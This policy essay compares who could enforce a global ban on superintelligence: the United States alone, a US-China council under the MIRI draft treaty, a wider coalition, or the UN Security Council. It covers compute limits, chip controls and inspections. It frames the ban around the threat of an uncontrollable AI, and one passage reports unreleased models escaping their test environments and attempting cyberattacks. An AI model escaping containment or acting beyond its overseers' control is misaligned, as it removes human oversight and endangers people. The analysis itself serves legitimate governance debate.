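# Who would enforce a global ban on superintelligence: the United States, the great powers, a treaty coalition or the UN Security Council

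## What enforcing a ban on superintelligence would involve

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies are openly trying to build it. A number of scientists, politicians and campaign groups want governments to ban its development internationally until agreed conditions are met, because nobody yet knows how to keep control of such a system.

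Proposals differ on when a ban should end. More than 800 public figures called in 2025 for a prohibition until scientists agree that the technology is safe and the public consents to it, as Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, describes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set a stricter condition in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want alignment research (the study of how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend) to have a years-long record of success first, and they think the wait could last decades. Their paper includes a model treaty of fifteen articles, known as the MIRI draft because they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end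 in catastrophe.

Anyone enforcing a ban must be able to recognise a violation, which is difficult with superintelligence. The MIRI draft defines it as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector can safely test for. Under the draft, any unauthorised AI development that exceeds the treaty's limits therefore counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the builder intended. A company that exceeded the limits only to build a better translation system would still be in breach. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's bill before the US Congress, uses much broader wording, covering systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks. A court could plausibly apply that wording to existing models.

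### Why a single violation might be enough

Most arms-control treaties survive some failure. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea joined, left and built them too. The treaty still generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low.

Scher and colleagues write that a superintelligence breakout "by anyone, anywhere, cannot be allowed to happen even once". A government with a nuclear bomb still controls it, and rivals can deter that government from using it. In their view, nobody would control a superintelligence once a government had built it, and there would be no second chance to prevent one. The ban would therefore have to cover countries that never signed it. They estimated in 2025 that an American halt would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught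 up, and that a joint American and Chinese halt, with no enforcement against anyone else, would probably gain a couple of years.

Many experts do not accept the premise in this strong form, as MIRI acknowledges. It cites a 2023 survey of researchers from the top AI conferences in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task, which means most respondents put the chance lower. MIRI replies that no other industry would be allowed to run a 10% risk of killing everyone. That is a strong reason to want a ban, but a weaker reason to treat each violation as the end of the world. At odds of one in ten, an enforcer also has to weigh the danger of intervening, and risking a war between nuclear powers might be worse than tolerating the violation.

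Other critics think humanity could live with superintelligence if governments licensed developers, built up defences early, or used the first human-level AIs to solve alignment. Scher and colleagues doubt all three proposals. They argue that defences may arrive too late, some weapons favour the attacker, and the early AIs might be untrustworthy.

The dispute also affects how many violators an enforcer should expect. Browne argues that no state has an interest in anyone building superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban, makes the same argument in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). Their claim holds if a superintelligence would escape its builder's control. But a government that believes it can keep control has an interest in building one, since an obedient superintelligence might bring it unrivalled economic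 and military power. Persuading governments of the danger would therefore reduce the number of violators.

### The four jobs of enforcement

Enforcement consists of detecting a violation, judging that it is one, denying the violator supplies, and compelling it to stop.

Large projects are the easiest to detect. The usual unit of measure is Nvidia's H100, a processor for AI work. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can be identified by its size and power draw, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Enforcers would need sales records, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections as well as satellites.

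Judging suspected violations is a separate task because the evidence will often be ambiguous. From the outside, chips training a forbidden model can look much like chips running a model for customers. Somebody has to weigh the evidence and hear the accused. Under the procedure in MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, a state has five days to answer an inquiry, after which a council, at first just the United States and China, may arbitrate.

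Denying supplies means keeping chips, and the machines that make them, away from anyone who might break the ban. A few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates around 90% of the most advanced processors inside them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines needed to make those processors. China is developing its own supply chain, which makes denial less effective. Under the MIRI draft, members would by default refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states that have not joined the agreement or have left it.

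Compelling compliance begins with sanctions and visa bans. The last resort is sabotage of a facility or a military attack on it, both of which the draft covers as "Protective Actions".

One body need not do all of this. In the nuclear field, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities but has no forces of its own. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, restricts sales of sensitive technology. The UN Security Council can order sanctions. Inspectors need access to other countries' secrets, and a government will grant that to a technical agency more readily than to a rival's military. Supply controls depend on the countries where the factories are, even if those countries have small armies. Only the most extreme forms of compulsion require military strength.

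The MIRI scheme divides the work in a similar way. A Coalition Technical Body tracks chips and coordinates inspections, the council rules on disputes, and member states impose the penalties. American and Chinese intelligence agencies also run their own checks, since neither government is likely to rely on anyone else's. The drawback of this division is that inspectors can find a violation and the states with the power to act can still do nothing. The argument over who should enforce a ban is therefore mostly about who decides that a state has broken it and compels that state to comply.

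### What the MIRI draft would police

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what an AI will be able to do before training it, so they propose limiting the amount of computation instead. They measure the size of a training run by its total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations.

| Limit | Rule in the MIRI draft | Scale |
|---|---|---|
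| 10^24 FLOP | No new training run may exceed it | A trillion trillion operations, or two years' work for 16 H100s |
| 10^23 FLOP | No further training of a model older than the treaty may exceed it | About ten weeks for 16 H100s |
| 10^22 FLOP | Runs between this size and 10^24 need advance approval and monitoring | About one week for 16 H100s |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Larger clusters must sit in declared, supervised facilities | Chips worth about $500,000 in 2025 |

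A small unsupervised cluster would be too slow to be of much use for breaking the ban. An H100 performs roughly a million billion operations a second, so sixteen of them can reach the 10^22 line in a week but would need two years of unbroken work to reach 10^24. Few individuals own that many. Splitting a big cluster into small ones would not help a cheat much, because chips that share a fast connection or work together over a network count as one cluster.

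But a large site with 100,000 H100s, running at the same rate per chip, would pass 10^24 in under three hours, well before an inspector could fly in. The MIRI draft therefore requires continuous monitoring of declared sites, using means such as resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If the monitors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the operator must switch the chips off. Any run between 10^22 and 10^24 also needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present.

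The upper limit is low by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and MIRI cites an estimate of about 30 models above 10^25 by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The draft would let people keep using existing models but bar companies from training successors on the same scale, so the enforcer would have to keep a large industry below a scale of training it had already reached.

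Counting the operations used in training is not enough to enforce a ban, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer. The computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, which a cluster small enough to escape supervision could do in a week. A single invention can bring a larger reduction than a typical year of progress. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed sevenfold on its own.

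The draft therefore also restricts some research. MIRI's list of restricted research covers more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, better AI chips, and techniques for spreading training across scattered machines. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis remain unrestricted. Policing research is more intrusive than counting chips, and Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about it. But they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, few enough for inspectors to interview.

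The scheme partly relies on an assumption from August 2025, when the authors wrote that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence much by doing research themselves. If finished models can do that, an enforcer has to monitor what people use them for as well as what people train. The authors expect this to be harder and perhaps impossible. This assumption is the part of their design most vulnerable to recent progress.

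### Four candidates

The United States could enforce the ban largely on its own, as a hegemon, meaning a state strong enough to set rules for others and make them comply. It would use its export controls, alliances and armed forces.

The United States and China could enforce the ban through a condominium, in which a few great powers rule together and each can block the others. The MIRI draft takes this form, with the two countries as the founding members of its council.

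A wider treaty coalition could bind its own members and enforce the ban collectively, without two powers in charge. Browne wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home and then bring in other states. Miotti describes a group whose members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against any outsider who tried to build superintelligence.

The UN Security Council already has legal authority over nearly every state. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can order sanctions or authorise force. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto such measures.

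A ban may or may not apply to its enforcer's own laboratories. Under the MIRI draft it would, because the United States and China would accept the same limits and inspectors as other members. A one-sided ban would exempt the enforcer, who would then resemble the sovereign described by the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, making laws for others without being subject to them. Some strategists want the United States to race ahead while slowing its opponents, which would become a one-sided ban if the slowing turned into a prohibition. Exemptions can blur the distinction. The MIRI draft lets its technical body approve runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as safety testing and medicine, unless the United States or China objects. If those two countries granted such exemptions mainly to themselves, the ban would become more one-sided even if the treaty's text stayed the same.

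### Where things stand in December 2026

No binding international ban on superintelligence exists, though there are calls for one and bills for national bans. In the United States, the Sanders and Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press, 2026). The bill would also commit the country to seeking a worldwide ban, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In Britain, more than 70 members of Parliament and peers asked Andy Burnham to back a ban bill from the MP Alex Sobel, but the government answered that this was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

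Heads of government have asked for less than a ban. In September 2026 the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, but none from a permanent member of the Security Council. The signatories want mandatory testing before release and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI that same week, while President Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

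The new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between Washington and Beijing is about AI in general. The White House uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) explained, and the Chinese announcement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls the same talks an AI dialogue. The two governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents. They made no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). MIRI's staged path towards its treaty places such channels well before any limit on training. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, as *US and China should stay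 clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recounted.

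## The case for enforcement led by the United States

The United States could start enforcing a ban on superintelligence without waiting for a treaty. It already restricts exports of AI chips, has alliances or close ties with most of the places that make them, and has intelligence services and armed forces that operate worldwide. The other three candidates would first have to settle who decides, and a violator could take advantage of the delay.

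An episode in June 2026 illustrates how quickly the United States can act. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) discussed it while it was still going on. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most powerful model in the world, on a Tuesday. By Friday it was offline because the Commerce Department had sent the company a private letter restricting foreign access. Congress did not vote, and users in Canada, a close ally, lost access along with users in rival countries.

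Speed matters most when breakout time (the time a violator needs to finish the forbidden work once it starts) is short. A US president could order action the day the evidence arrived, without the inquiry and arbitration that the MIRI draft provides for. But if the United States decides alone, nobody can overrule it when it is wrong. In 2003 it invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that its own inspectors later found no longer existed.

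American intelligence and alliances have stopped nuclear weapons programmes without a war. In the mid-1970s Washington pressed South Korea into cancelling its purchase of a French plant that could have extracted plutonium for bombs. In 1988 it made Taiwan close a research reactor after Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear engineer who had been informing the CIA, defected. Both governments relied on American protection. But a hegemon has to weigh enforcement against its other interests. Washington tolerated Pakistan's nuclear programme for much of the 1980s because it wanted Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

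The strongest part of the case may be US leverage over chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium because chips, unlike algorithms or data, are physical objects that governments can control directly. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), head of national security at Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that companies made probably a hundred times as many of them. Chhabra also pointed out that China cannot legally buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines. The first Trump administration urged the Dutch government to block those sales.

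### Why one strong state might pay for everyone

The general argument for a single enforcer is called hegemonic stability theory. It goes back to the economist Charles Kindleberger, who argued in *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and so long because no country stabilised the world economy. Some country had to keep its market open to goods that others could not sell, keep lending abroad in bad times, and supply cash in a banking panic. Britain had done this before 1914 but could no longer afford to, and the United States had the money but was unwilling. Kindleberger concluded that the world economy needs a single country to keep it stable.

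Later writers put this in terms of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they help to pay. Suppose enforcing a rule costs 100 a year and spares the world losses of 1,000. If a hundred equal states share the benefit, each gains 10, so none will pay 100 alone, and each hopes the others will. A state large enough to receive 30% of the benefit gains 300, so it will pay the full 100 even if no other state contributes.

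The political scientist Robert Gilpin argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that a dominant state makes and enforces rules chiefly to serve its own interests, and that other states go along partly because they benefit from the order and partly because they fear its power. He also argued that such an order does not last, because the costs of dominance rise and rivals grow faster, and that in the past a great war usually decided who would write the next rules. A ban that has to hold for decades might outlast American dominance. Chhabra's testimony, which is mostly about American strengths, also records that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and has more than 200 times America's shipbuilding capacity.

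The theory also has a gap in its logic. Duncan Snidal showed in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) that a small group can supply a public good too. In the example above, two states that each receive 9% of the benefit would gain 90 apiece, which is too little for either to act alone, but both would have a net gain if they split the cost.

The theory needs some adjusting for superintelligence. If one violation could kill everyone, even a small country would benefit on balance from enforcing a ban, but few countries would be able to, and the United States would be the most able. The bigger problem is that the United States would be tempted to break the ban, because it is the country best placed to build superintelligence. Kindleberger's stabiliser had no similar temptation to start a banking panic. The theory therefore gives much more reason to expect Washington to enforce a ban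 on others than to obey one itself.

### Plans for an American lead

American strategists took up the idea of a single leader in 2024, though they wanted that leader to win the race to superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade and give its owner a decisive military advantage. He expected the US government to take charge of building it, and wanted the laboratories secured against Chinese spies. He thought a lead of a year or two would leave some time for safety work. Under his plan, other countries would share in the peaceful benefits if they accepted rules against proliferation, and Washington would offer China a deal once China saw that it would lose.

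Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a related plan a few months later in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under what he called an "entente" strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure the chip supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use military superiority to put pressure on other countries and offer a share in the benefits of AI to those that supported it, until even its main adversaries preferred to stop competing.

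Anthropic's *2028* (2026) turned this into a policy programme with two scenarios. In the first, Washington closes the loopholes in its export controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models by training on their outputs. Democracies then lead by 12 to 24 months in 2028. In the second, Washington does neither, and Chinese companies catch up or overtake. Anthropic put the American lead in May 2026 at several months or more. It argues that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models without proper testing, and that safety talks with China would go best from a position of clear advantage. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this policy, because it sells models that compete with Chinese ones.

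In all these plans, the leading country builds the technology while denying its rivals the means to do so. The plans therefore support at most a one-sided ban, and none of them proposes one. The argument for using a lead to improve safety does not support a full ban either, because a country that has agreed not to build superintelligence does not need extra months to build it carefully.

Amodei has since asked for stricter rules at home. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he calls for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block their release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He accepts that tougher measures may be necessary if AI becomes more like weaponisable nuclear material. Those measures could include a ban, but he does not propose one now.

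### Goldstein and Salib's threat

A country that is ahead can also use its lead to bargain. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib propose a deal under which the United States and China both pace their AI development. They argue that China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. They were writing after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development, and after several unreleased models had recently broken out of their test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks.

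The subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, summarises the exchange. Washington can most readily throttle computing power, by restricting the sale of chips, their rental in foreign data centres, and the supply and servicing of the machines that Chinese chipmakers use.

The threat of throttling changes what China can expect if it refuses a deal. Without throttling, China can stay out and follow a few months behind the United States, and perhaps overtake it if American companies slow down. Throttling would make China fall further behind. If China joins, American companies have to slow down too, and the United States gives up the plan of keeping China a year or two behind. That is a large concession, because many of the people in Washington who favour chip controls want them in order to stay ahead.

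Washington cannot use the same chip controls both to restrict China unconditionally and to bargain for a slowdown. If the controls will stay in place whatever China does, China gains nothing by agreeing. For them to work as leverage, China has to believe that they will tighten if it refuses and ease if it accepts. Easing them is risky under a ban, because chips released to China as a reward would shorten its breakout time if the deal collapsed. Washington could reduce that risk by releasing chips only to data centres under international supervision, or by offering a different reward.

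Goldstein and Salib had argued for cooperation a year and a half earlier. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) called collaboration the rational American response to Chinese progress, and *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) proposed that both governments back a single laboratory. The threat is a new way to pursue a similar goal, but it is doubtful that it would work on the present governments. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, published shortly before their proposal, Campbell (2026) judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely, though he saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the worst risks. A ban would require more of both sides than a pacing deal, which would only slow development.

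### Chip controls in practice

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 shows this leverage in use. Chinese companies had been getting round the export controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Advanced AI chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, published that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster (BIS is the Commerce Department's export-control bureau). The Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to chips abroad entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 article in *The Business Times*. An enforcer of a ban would need rules of this kind, which depend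 on who is using a chip as well as where it is.

American policy has been much less steady than this rule suggests. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes how the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling AI chips to China in August 2025 in return for 15% of the revenue. In December the administration also approved sales of the more capable H200. Washington now has less leverage to trade for Chinese restraint because it sold part of it for money.

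The dispute continued after the new rule. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China can exploit, and Lee (2026), in *Nvidia Chips to China*, assembles a timeline of the warnings, actions and inaction behind the affair. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group describes American policy as torn between making deals with China and strictly enforcing the controls, and considers a middle path more likely than either. That would be a serious weakness for a ban that cannot survive one violation, even if it might be good enough for trade policy.

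China is also replacing American chips with its own. According to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Beijing has told data centre operators to buy more than half their semiconductors from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half their tools at home. Experts disagree about how much the controls contribute to this. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that dependence on foreign chips motivates China to build up its AI, so tighter controls strengthen that drive. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls raised Chinese companies' costs, but that the companies responded with more efficient models and software. Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began, and that finding more efficient methods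 itself takes a lot of computing power.

An analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues for loosening the controls. It points out that the Chinese company Zhipu built its latest model with Huawei chips, and that the controls give Chinese suppliers the high end of the world's biggest chip market. The argument depends on superintelligence being far off, but most supporters of a ban believe it is near.

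Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. That gap may be wide enough to preserve an American lead, but it is nowhere near enough to enforce a ban. Nvidia sells the equivalent of millions of H100s a year, so 4% of its output is probably still more than 100,000, enough to exceed the MIRI draft's training limit within hours. Export controls can slow a country that makes its own chips, but stopping it requires either its consent to inspections or some form of coercion beyond trade.

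Smuggling adds to the supply. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range is a problem for enforcement, because an enforcer has to know roughly how many chips are missing before it can look for them.

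The United States also depends on its allies, because much of the chip supply chain is in the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, argue that the United States has to rally its partners to keep chipmaking equipment from China. Maintenance is one gap in the controls. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, reports that China's new lithography tools are not yet ready for production, but that American and allied companies speed up the tools' development by continuing to service equipment there. Chiu thinks the United States can respond under its existing export rules. It claims authority over some foreign-made goods that rely on American technology, so it can sometimes act before its allies agree. If it did so for decades, allied governments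 would have good reason to develop suppliers that American rules don't cover.

### Whether others would see a bid for dominance

Other governments could easily read an American ban as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Some Chinese experts already read much milder proposals that way. When American AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported the view that supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China and preserve American technological hegemony. It appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, but the suspicion has some basis. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, had said that week that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a belief among strategic planners that the first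 country to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most tasks, will found a "hundred-year dynasty".

The mistrust extends to agreements that bind both sides. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, the columnist recalls reminding a counterpart in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

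This would weaken enforcement, because a government that thinks the ban is a trick will hide chips, pay for substitutes and help others evade the rules. It may also decide that American laboratories most need inspecting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and an AI system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war unless American development slows, and the two governments agree on monitoring that applies mostly to the United States.

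Defenders of American leadership can answer that a leader could accept limits on itself before imposing them on others. The political scientist John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that the United States made its power acceptable to its allies after 1945 by tying itself into institutions such as NATO, which gave weaker states a voice and made it harder for Washington to dominate or abandon them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) draws on the same field of research to examine how a United States with powerful AI could reassure countries that fear it would trample on their interests. To apply this approach to a ban, Washington would halt its own laboratories and let in foreign inspectors before cutting off anyone else's supplies.

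A country that halts first takes a risk that grows with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) concludes that a country is exposed if it holds back alone, but that both countries benefit if they hold back together. It also finds that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret project could reach the paused frontier sooner even if the gap in ability has not changed. The United States could therefore halt without China only for a limited time.

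The American lead in AI might last longer if Washington has overestimated China. In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that people who expect China to win the race if the United States slows down misread China's capabilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether China is trying to build superintelligence first, judging by its public words and conduct. Neither argument rules out a secret programme, but both suggest that the United States could risk making the first move.

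Other countries would also have to believe that the United States would stay bound by the ban. Its government told the Security Council in 2025 that it rejects centralised international control of AI, and it has reversed its policy on chip sales more than once. An act of Congress would be harder to reverse than a letter from the Commerce Department. Foreign inspectors in American data centres would make cheating harder to hide, though other countries could not easily punish the United States if it broke the ban. Both safeguards would make the American commitment more credible, but they would also slow American enforcement. If the United States had to satisfy Chinese inspectors before it could act against anyone else, it would be sharing enforcement with China.

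## The case for joint enforcement by the United States and China

Under joint enforcement, the United States and China would both halt their own work on superintelligence, check on each other, and decide together what to do about anyone else who broke the ban. The MIRI draft is the most detailed design for such an arrangement. It calls the whole membership a coalition and aims for every country to join, but its governing Executive Council begins with only two members.

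### How the two-member council would work

Under Article III, the council oversees the Coalition Technical Body, which keeps the treaty's detailed rules up to date. The council appoints the technical body's Director-General for a four-year term and can end the term early. Every new council decision needs the agreement of both members, and if they don't agree, the existing rules stay in place. Either member can also veto the technical body's decisions.

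| Matter | The United States and China | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| Technical rules | Either can veto a change | No vote |
| Short-notice inspections | Both must approve each one | Can request one |
| Information | Receive everything the technical body collects | Receive what the council or technical body shares |
| Amendments | Take effect once both agree | Can suggest them, and receive notice with reasons |
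| Council debates | Take part by right | Take part if the council invites them |
| Regular budget | Pay for it | No contribution required |

Requiring consensus prevents either government from relaxing the ban alone, but it also lets either one stop the limits from keeping up with progress. In an emergency, the Director-General can lower the training limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both council members approve it. If one member kept refusing while training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a training run at the legal limit could produce what once took 27 times as much computation. The draft's restrictions on research should slow that trend, but if they fail, deadlock would gradually loosen the ban without a vote.

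Article X covers inspections and intelligence. Any member can ask for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a site where it suspects a violation. Once the council approves, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and officials can watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. Each country must accept up to 20 challenge inspections a year.

Since both council members must approve each visit, the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. By contrast, challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues took the idea, go ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop them.

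The separate checks by American and Chinese intelligence agencies are meant to make up for this. Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to both governments unfiltered. Members promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote monitoring, not to hide things from them, and to grant whistleblowers asylum. An American analyst who suspected a Chinese data centre could therefore keep studying it even if Beijing refused a visit. The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow similarly made each government responsible for checking the other. But punishing a violation by a council member would be harder than detecting it, because the council could not act without the violator's consent.

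Article XIV gives the two powers control over changes to the treaty. The council sends proposed amendments to all members with an explanation, but the amendments take effect as soon as the council agrees. Other members can make suggestions, which the council must consider but need not adopt, and can attend a review conference every three years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is far harder to change, and its parties have never amended it. An amendment needs a majority of all the parties, including every recognised nuclear power, and even then binds only the countries that ratify it.

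### Why the authors chose two members

Scher and colleagues argue that most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, so a ban that left out either country would fail, and that each has enough power to insist on a large say. They leave the council's final membership to negotiation but expect that other countries with significant power, or with particular leverage over AI, may join.

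Supporters of joint enforcement also want rules that can change quickly. Suppose each council member has a 90% chance of supporting a sensible change, independently of the others. If every member has a veto, the change passes 81% of the time with two members, 59% with five, and about 21% with fifteen. Real governments don't decide independently, and two rivals may disagree far more often than one time in ten. A larger council could also use majority votes instead of vetoes, but it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing letting other countries outvote it on its own AI industry.

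The third reason is that the United States and China could get other states to join. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to bring in nearly all of them by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and by sanctioning those that hold out.

Joint enforcement would also fix the biggest weakness of American export controls, which is that they cannot stop a country that makes its own chips. If China joined, its chip factories would be subject to inspection, and countries outside the ban would have no large supplier. A government under American pressure could also no longer rely on China for diplomatic protection. Pakistan and North Korea had great-power patrons while they built nuclear weapons, and a joint ban would leave a violator with few potential patrons.

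This argument assumes that both governments want the ban. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. If China remained unconvinced, the United States might threaten to restrict China's computing power unless it joined, as Goldstein and Salib propose for an agreement to slow development. But China would probably be less committed to enforcing the ban if it joined under threat.

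### The comparison with wartime alliances

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) cites rivals and enemies who joined forces against something they feared more, in response to the objection that two rivals are unlikely to run such a scheme together for decades. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia. Britain and France, enemies in the Napoleonic Wars, fought Russia together in the Crimea 39 years after those wars ended. Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union when Germany invaded it in 1941.

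MIRI concludes from these cases that governments will accept enormous costs when the threat is serious enough. At its peak, the Second World War took more than 40% of American GDP. A wartime alliance also aims to defeat its enemy rather than deter it. MIRI thinks deterrence would fail against superintelligence because some powerful people will always believe they can win the race, so a coalition has to make building it impossible. The United States and China might not need to be equally convinced of the danger. In a scenario MIRI finds plausible, one is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate.

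MIRI prefers this comparison to one with nuclear non-proliferation, although it borrows many non-proliferation tools, including export controls and monitoring. Non-proliferation tries to stop a dangerous technology from spreading but lets its existing owners keep it. MIRI wants nobody, including the superpowers, to have superintelligence. It also wants to stop the research that leads there, so that anyone who cheated would have to do years of scientific work in secret as well as a final training run. If the leading countries kept advancing, every year would bring new methods for others to steal or copy.

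The comparison does more to explain why enemies might start cooperating than how they would continue. MIRI concedes that a coalition lasts only as long as its threat, and that superintelligence is not an external enemy in the way a hostile army is. The alliance against Germany ended within months of victory, and the Chinese civil war resumed in 1946. A ban might have to last much longer than either alliance. The better it worked, the less evidence of danger people would see, and governments might start to question why they were still paying for it.

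Wartime allies did not have to give up their own weapons or open their laboratories to each other. The United States built the atomic bomb during World War II without telling its Soviet ally, and Soviet spies stole the design. A joint ban would have to prevent coalition members from running secret projects like that.

### What Washington and Moscow did about nuclear weapons

The closest precedent for two-power enforcement is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it together while each was aiming thousands of warheads at the other.

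The first attempt at joint action by the United States and the Soviet Union failed. In 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on stopping China's nuclear programme, possibly by force. Khrushchev had already fallen out with Beijing, but he was not interested. China tested a bomb the following year.

The prospect of more nuclear powers then brought the two governments closer. Moscow's main fear was West Germany. The United States was considering a shared NATO nuclear fleet that would have given West Germans a role in handling the weapons, and the Soviet government refused any treaty that allowed it. Under a compromise reached by the end of 1966, Washington gave up the fleet but could keep its own weapons on allied soil under American control. In August 1967 the two governments submitted identical draft treaties to a disarmament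 committee they co-chaired in Geneva. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968.

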